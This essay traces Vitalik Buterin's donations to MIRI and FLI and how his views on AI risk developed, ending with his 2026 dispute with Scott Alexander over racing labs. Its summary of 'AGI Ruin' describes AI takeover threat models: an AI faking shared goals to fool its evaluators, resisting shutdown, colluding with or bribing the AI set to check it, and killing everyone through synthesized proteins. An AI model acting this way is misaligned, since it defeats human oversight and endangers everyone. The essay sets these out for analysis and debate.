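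Effective altruism had also influenced Buterin long before the Facebook thread. He told 80,000 Hours that he "fully identified as EA" in 2021, and that he had absorbed the ideas online from LessWrong, GiveWell and Scott Alexander's blog. FLI's case is different because it had presented a plan to him.

### A commitment or a share of a windfall

The 2017 gift is the main evidence for a lasting commitment to MIRI. Buterin made it more than three years before the dog coins, after reading Yudkowsky's essays and writing about AI safety himself. He then seems to have given smaller sums, and in 2021 he remembered MIRI during a few frantic days.

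Since 2018 MIRI had kept most of its new research private by default, which it thought made its work harder for donors to judge. In December 2020 it reported slow progress on the research it had started in 2017 and said it needed to change course. A donor who went by recent published results would have had little reason to send it $4.4 million, so Buterin probably gave because he already trusted its people or its aims.

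MIRI seems to have been one of several interests for Buterin, judging by the amounts he gave. He gave SENS about three times as much as MIRI in the winter of 2017–18, and GiveWell more than twelve times as much in 2021. Both of his large gifts to MIRI came when cryptocurrency prices were high, and MIRI's other cryptocurrency donors also gave when prices were high. Their share of MIRI's fundraising fell from 66% in 2017 to about 6% a year later, after prices had dropped.

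MIRI's tiny share of the 2021 money is weaker evidence than it looks, because Buterin did not know how much the tokens would bring in. By his estimates, FLI would get two to six times as much as MIRI, but it got more than 110 times as much. If he had been right about both token gifts, MIRI would have received about 4% or 5% of the value of the six gifts.

His estimates also help explain why he said in the interview that his 2021 gifts were "a pretty broad spray", with the largest share going to global public health. In cash, GiveWell and CryptoRelief together got about $524 million, only slightly more than FLI's $500 million. By his estimates, they would have got up to $79 million between them and FLI no more than $25 million, so he thought he was giving much more to public health than to FLI.

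Buterin called this an "internet EA" way of giving, and contrasted it with the heavy focus on AI among effective altruists in Berkeley, where MIRI is based. His general rule was to "half-ass every charity philosophy at the same time". He compared this to his diet, in which he cuts down on sugar because some people recommend keto and eats more vegetables because others recommend eating plants.

The gifts fit that rule better than they fit a plan to fund AI safety above all else. He gave enough to become the second-largest named donor on MIRI's list, after the foundation Open Philanthropy, but he did not keep giving on that scale. If he had given over $1 million before the 2021 gift, as MIRI wrote, then its total for him as of April 2026 includes at most about $33,000 given after that gift.

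## His 2022 warnings about unfriendly AI, and what he kept and changed afterwards

In June 2022, thirteen months after his largest gift to MIRI, Buterin wrote on Twitter that unfriendly AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's future over the next one to two centuries. Alongside this warning he shared *AGI Ruin*, a new essay listing Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone.

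A follower suggested that a third world war was the bigger risk at the moment. Buterin replied that a really bad war might kill one to two billion people, mostly by disrupting food supplies, but that "a bad AI could truly kill off humanity for good" (Slashdot, *Are Unfriendly AI the Biggest Risk to Humanity?*, 2022). He was comparing the worst that each could do, so someone could agree with him and still think that war was the more likely disaster in 2022.

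He also praised dath ilan, a society in Yudkowsky's fiction whose members cooperate far better than real people do. One can admire dath ilan without accepting Yudkowsky's arguments about AI.

Buterin had shown an interest in the subject between the 2016 essay and these posts. In an interview, *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he proposed tokens for people who work on a public good before the world values it. Future governments might buy the tokens to thank them. His examples included cutting carbon emissions and perhaps "AI research itself", a phrase that covers much more than safety. The show notes link to his 2016 essay and to MIRI. He was also still giving to MIRI, whose *July 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reports a gift of ether worth $230,910. This accounts for nearly all of the smaller gifts whose dates were uncertain.

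### What "AGI Ruin" argues

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle roughly any mental task a person can. Yudkowsky argued that a system much smarter than people could find a way to kill everyone. In his example, it emails DNA sequences to a company that turns them into proteins, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins, which assemble into microscopic machinery. Nobody would be left to learn from a mistake like that, so developers have to get the AI's goals right on what he called the "first critical try".

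Developers can experiment safely only on weaker systems, and Yudkowsky expected many of the lessons to fail on stronger ones. For example, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can pretend to share its developers' goals, so tests on a weaker one may never reveal the problem. Training also rewards whatever human judges approve of, and an AI can win approval by fooling them. Nobody knows how to look inside the system and check. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people switch it off.

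Yudkowsky did not think one careful developer could solve this by holding back. He expected that two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could too. The leader would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he did not advocate this and used it only to show roughly how much power the act would take. An AI that powerful would already be dangerous, so the leader would have to solve the original problem first.

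The essay also contains an objection to ideas Buterin explored in 2015 and 2016. Buterin hoped that DAOs could cooperate by reading each other's code. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to cooperate this way and to leave humans out, because humans cannot reason reliably about such code. If people set one AI to check another's designs, the designer could promise the checker half the universe for approving them. Buterin's separate teams would offer no protection against AIs that can make such a deal.

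By sharing the essay, Buterin endorsed its subject, and in his reply about world war he agreed with Yudkowsky that extinction is different in kind from other disasters. But Yudkowsky thought disaster was close to certain with existing methods, while Buterin in 2023 put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 10%. A danger with a 10% probability can still be the biggest one facing humanity, so his 2022 statement did not commit him to anything like Yudkowsky's estimate.

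In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that his figure had dropped to 8% or 9%, partly because progress over the previous year had felt smaller than in the year before. He agreed with his interviewer that a risk of this size is awkward to act on, and compared it to Covid. He said that if Covid had killed 45% of those infected, everyone would have agreed to close everything down early.

### "My techno-optimism" and d/acc

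Buterin set out his own programme on 27 November 2023 in "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and thought that even a decade's delay was very harmful. But he argued that people must choose which technologies to speed up, because the pursuit of profit will not lead to good choices. Jaan Tallinn, who had commented on the 2016 essay, gave feedback on this one too, as did Nate Soares of MIRI.

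He made an exception of AI because he saw it as "a new type of mind" (FXStreet, 2023). A superintelligence with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources, including the Earth's, and to protect itself from threats, which could include people. Nobody knows how to give it a goal of protecting people that would hold up in situations its designers did not foresee. Buterin called this argument speculative but thought it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny. According to FXStreet, he also cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing humanity at 5–10%.

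He also feared that people would survive only as pets. He compared a superintelligence under human orders to an adult whose legal owner is an eight-year-old, and guessed that the adult could talk the child into signing a release. He feared permanent dictatorship too. Even a despot used to have limited attention and depend on people who might refuse orders, but AI could watch everyone and robots could make up the army. He told 80,000 Hours that taking the fear of dictatorship seriously helped the essay appeal to readers on both sides of the argument over AI.

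The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin asked of each technology whether it makes attack or defence easier, and proposed speeding up the ones that favour defence. He divided them into four kinds:

- physical resilience, such as supplies that don't depend on long international chains
- defence against disease, such as better air quality, early detection and fast vaccines
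- computer security, including blockchains and cryptography
- defence against deception, such as fact-checking notes that appear only if people across the political spectrum approve of them

Part of his reasoning came from an experiment in the Ethereum community. Gitcoin, which distributes grants according to public support, tried his suggestion of letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated it. He concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward good, and that defensive technology can sometimes remove the need to respond. Faster vaccines, for instance, reduce the need to go after people who spread a disease.

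Buterin acknowledged that this left the problem of superintelligence unresolved. He considered putting one international body in charge, and ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather let a single group monopolize advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine. He also considered having many competing AIs, but feared that the strongest could improve itself and gain a permanent lead. He preferred to merge people with AI, starting with tools that keep a human involved at each step and moving on to brain-computer interfaces and perhaps uploaded minds. This was the most speculative part of the essay, and it has no precursor in his earlier writing on AI safety.

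### The dispute with Scott Alexander

In late 2026 Buterin applied these ideas to a plan from Scott Alexander, whom he had admired since he was a teenager. Alexander had criticized SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people at AI companies who believe the work could destroy the world should quit and say so publicly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supported a global pause as Plan A. But he wanted to keep a fallback, Plan C, in which safety-minded companies would race ahead and agree on a pause among themselves just before AI becomes really dangerous. They would use their lead to make one AI safe, then release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

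Buterin replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), with "medium confidence". He credited Alexander's essays of the 2010s with ideas that became "a cornerstone of my own philosophy", and argued that Plan C is their exact opposite. Alexander had called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin classed Plan C as a symmetric weapon, like violence, because any group that thinks itself good can use it to justify racing. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he predicted that several such groups would come to see each other as threats.

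Alexander replied that he did favour a mutual pause, but that failing to get one is no reason for the better side to surrender. For example, he thinks war is evil but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

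The analogies differ because a soldier who defends Ukraine does not bring extinction closer, while a lab that races may do so even if it means well. Alexander has to answer that the worse labs would develop the technology anyway, and that a better lab's lead would provide useful time.

Buterin's 2015 rule, to cooperate only with the virtuous, fits Alexander's refusal to surrender better than it fits an unconditional demand to stop. But Buterin doubted that rival labs could trust each other enough for such a rule to work. EconoTimes reports that he offered SURA as only one option, alongside purely beneficial work and a quiet exit.

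### What he kept

The evidence that Buterin's views stayed the same is strongest on extinction. In 2016 he imagined an AI that kills everyone to cure cancer, and in 2022 he distinguished that kind of outcome from even a terrible war. His 2023 essay repeats the comparison and adds that some islands of civilization would survive a nuclear war, an artificial pandemic or the worst climate change.

Decentralization also connects the two periods, though less simply. The curators he proposed in 2016 could stop a payment but not take the money. Ten years later he applied the same principle of limited power to AI, suggesting a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's parameters between jurisdictions so that no organization controlled them all. He became more cautious about redundancy. In 2016 his biggest lesson from blockchains was to have separate teams build the same thing. By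 2023 he was using Ethereum to show how much effort this takes. One team's software had run on more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. If one AI became far stronger than the rest, nobody could restore the balance.

Delay is a weaker link, since the early texts only resemble the later discussion. The 2016 essay recommended waiting periods, and in 2019 Buterin gave Wiblin and Harris the example of a savings wallet that makes the owner wait a day before withdrawing money, so that friends can help replace a stolen key in time. These delays give people time to notice a particular theft. A ten-year delay to advanced AI would hold back a whole technology and its benefits, and the case for a one-day wait on withdrawals does not show whether that is worthwhile.

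Buterin continued to trust verification but applied it to different things. His early proposals were for checking the code of DAOs. In 2023 he promoted zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. For example, people can prove they are citizens of a country without revealing their identities. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists cryptographic checks among his current safeguards. These tools follow naturally from his early work and can check the people and institutions around an AI, but they do not solve Yudkowsky's problem of determining the AI's goals.

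### What he changed

In 2023 Buterin began to judge technologies by whether they favour attack or defence. He traced this test to effective altruists' work on "differential technology development", and cited a 2022 paper by Oxford researchers. His early essays proposed defences for particular systems but did not sort technologies in this way. He came closest in the 2019 interview, where he calculated that if people spread out evenly over the Earth's land, there would be 51 per square kilometre, and nuclear bombs would be a less cost-efficient way to kill them than hiring samurai. His gifts are a better precedent than his essays, because CryptoRelief and Balvi were funding defences against disease before he named the programme.

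His support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is also recent. In 2023 he asked whether governments might ban the most advanced AI research and require any research still allowed to be open source. In 2026 he expressed sympathy for open-weight labs in China and elsewhere. According to EconoTimes, his main reason was that countries would otherwise depend on a few companies that plan to share the gains mainly with their own countries' populations.

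This resembles his early enthusiasm for DAOs with public code but does not follow from it. Publishing a model's parameters lets people run it, but unlike a simple DAO's code, the parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Publishing them also gives the model to people who may misuse it. Yudkowsky warned in *AGI Ruin* that an open-source group might destroy the world a year after the leading companies were stopped.

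Buterin's time horizon for AI risk appears to have shortened, though not steadily. In 2022 he wrote of a threat over the next one to two centuries. In 2024 he thought disaster within five years had become less likely than it seemed a year earlier. Bitcoinist then reported that, in a follow-up to his 2023 essay, he warned that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. By November 2026 he was noting that AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years. The change is smaller than it looks, because a threat over the next two centuries might arrive at any time within them.

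### Where he parts from MIRI and FLI

MIRI now calls for an aggressive policy response to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The argument is that the first critical try has to succeed, because if the first uncontrolled superintelligence kills everyone, no later version can repair the damage. In 2023 Buterin drew hope from air pollution and the ozone layer, but in those cases people had decades to fix the damage from earlier technology with better technology and international agreements. A faster vaccine or a safer computer may not be enough to stop an uncontrolled superintelligence.

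Buterin's best reply is that enforcing a ban could require a dangerous amount of power. He wrote in 2023 that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can find every small group working with ordinary hardware. A government that powerful could become the permanent dictatorship he fears. But this objection is strongest against a permanent ban. A pause of several years could focus on the largest computing centres, and his own polls suggest that people would accept a pause more readily than a monopoly. He and MIRI are therefore closer on whether to slow down than on how much power to give the enforcer.

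His giving to MIRI also appears to have stopped after May 2021. His total on MIRI's list of contributors, as of April 2026, is only about $11 more than the sum of his gifts through that month, including the one in 2019. That may reflect disagreement, a change of interests or the end of the windfall.

He broke more openly with FLI, distancing himself in March 2026 from its political campaigning because he had come to distrust well-funded political action as a way to make AI safe. His tokens had brought FLI far more than he expected, so it could campaign on a scale he had not planned for. His 2023 essay helps explain his distrust, since he argued there that rules restricting AI to a few developers might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of permanent centralized control. A well-funded campaign that won such rules could concentrate power further.

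The argument for FLI's approach is that a law can restrain a company that wants to build something dangerous, while defensive technology cannot. Buterin accepted part of this argument in his follow-up essay, which, according to Bitcoinist, called for strong liability and regulatory safeguards. Somebody has to persuade legislators to pass such rules, and the companies that would bear the cost can afford to lobby against them. Buterin would need to show that a smaller or more decentralized campaign could still win.

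His early writing gives little sign of this dispute. In 2016 he had not yet given anyone the money to run a campaign.
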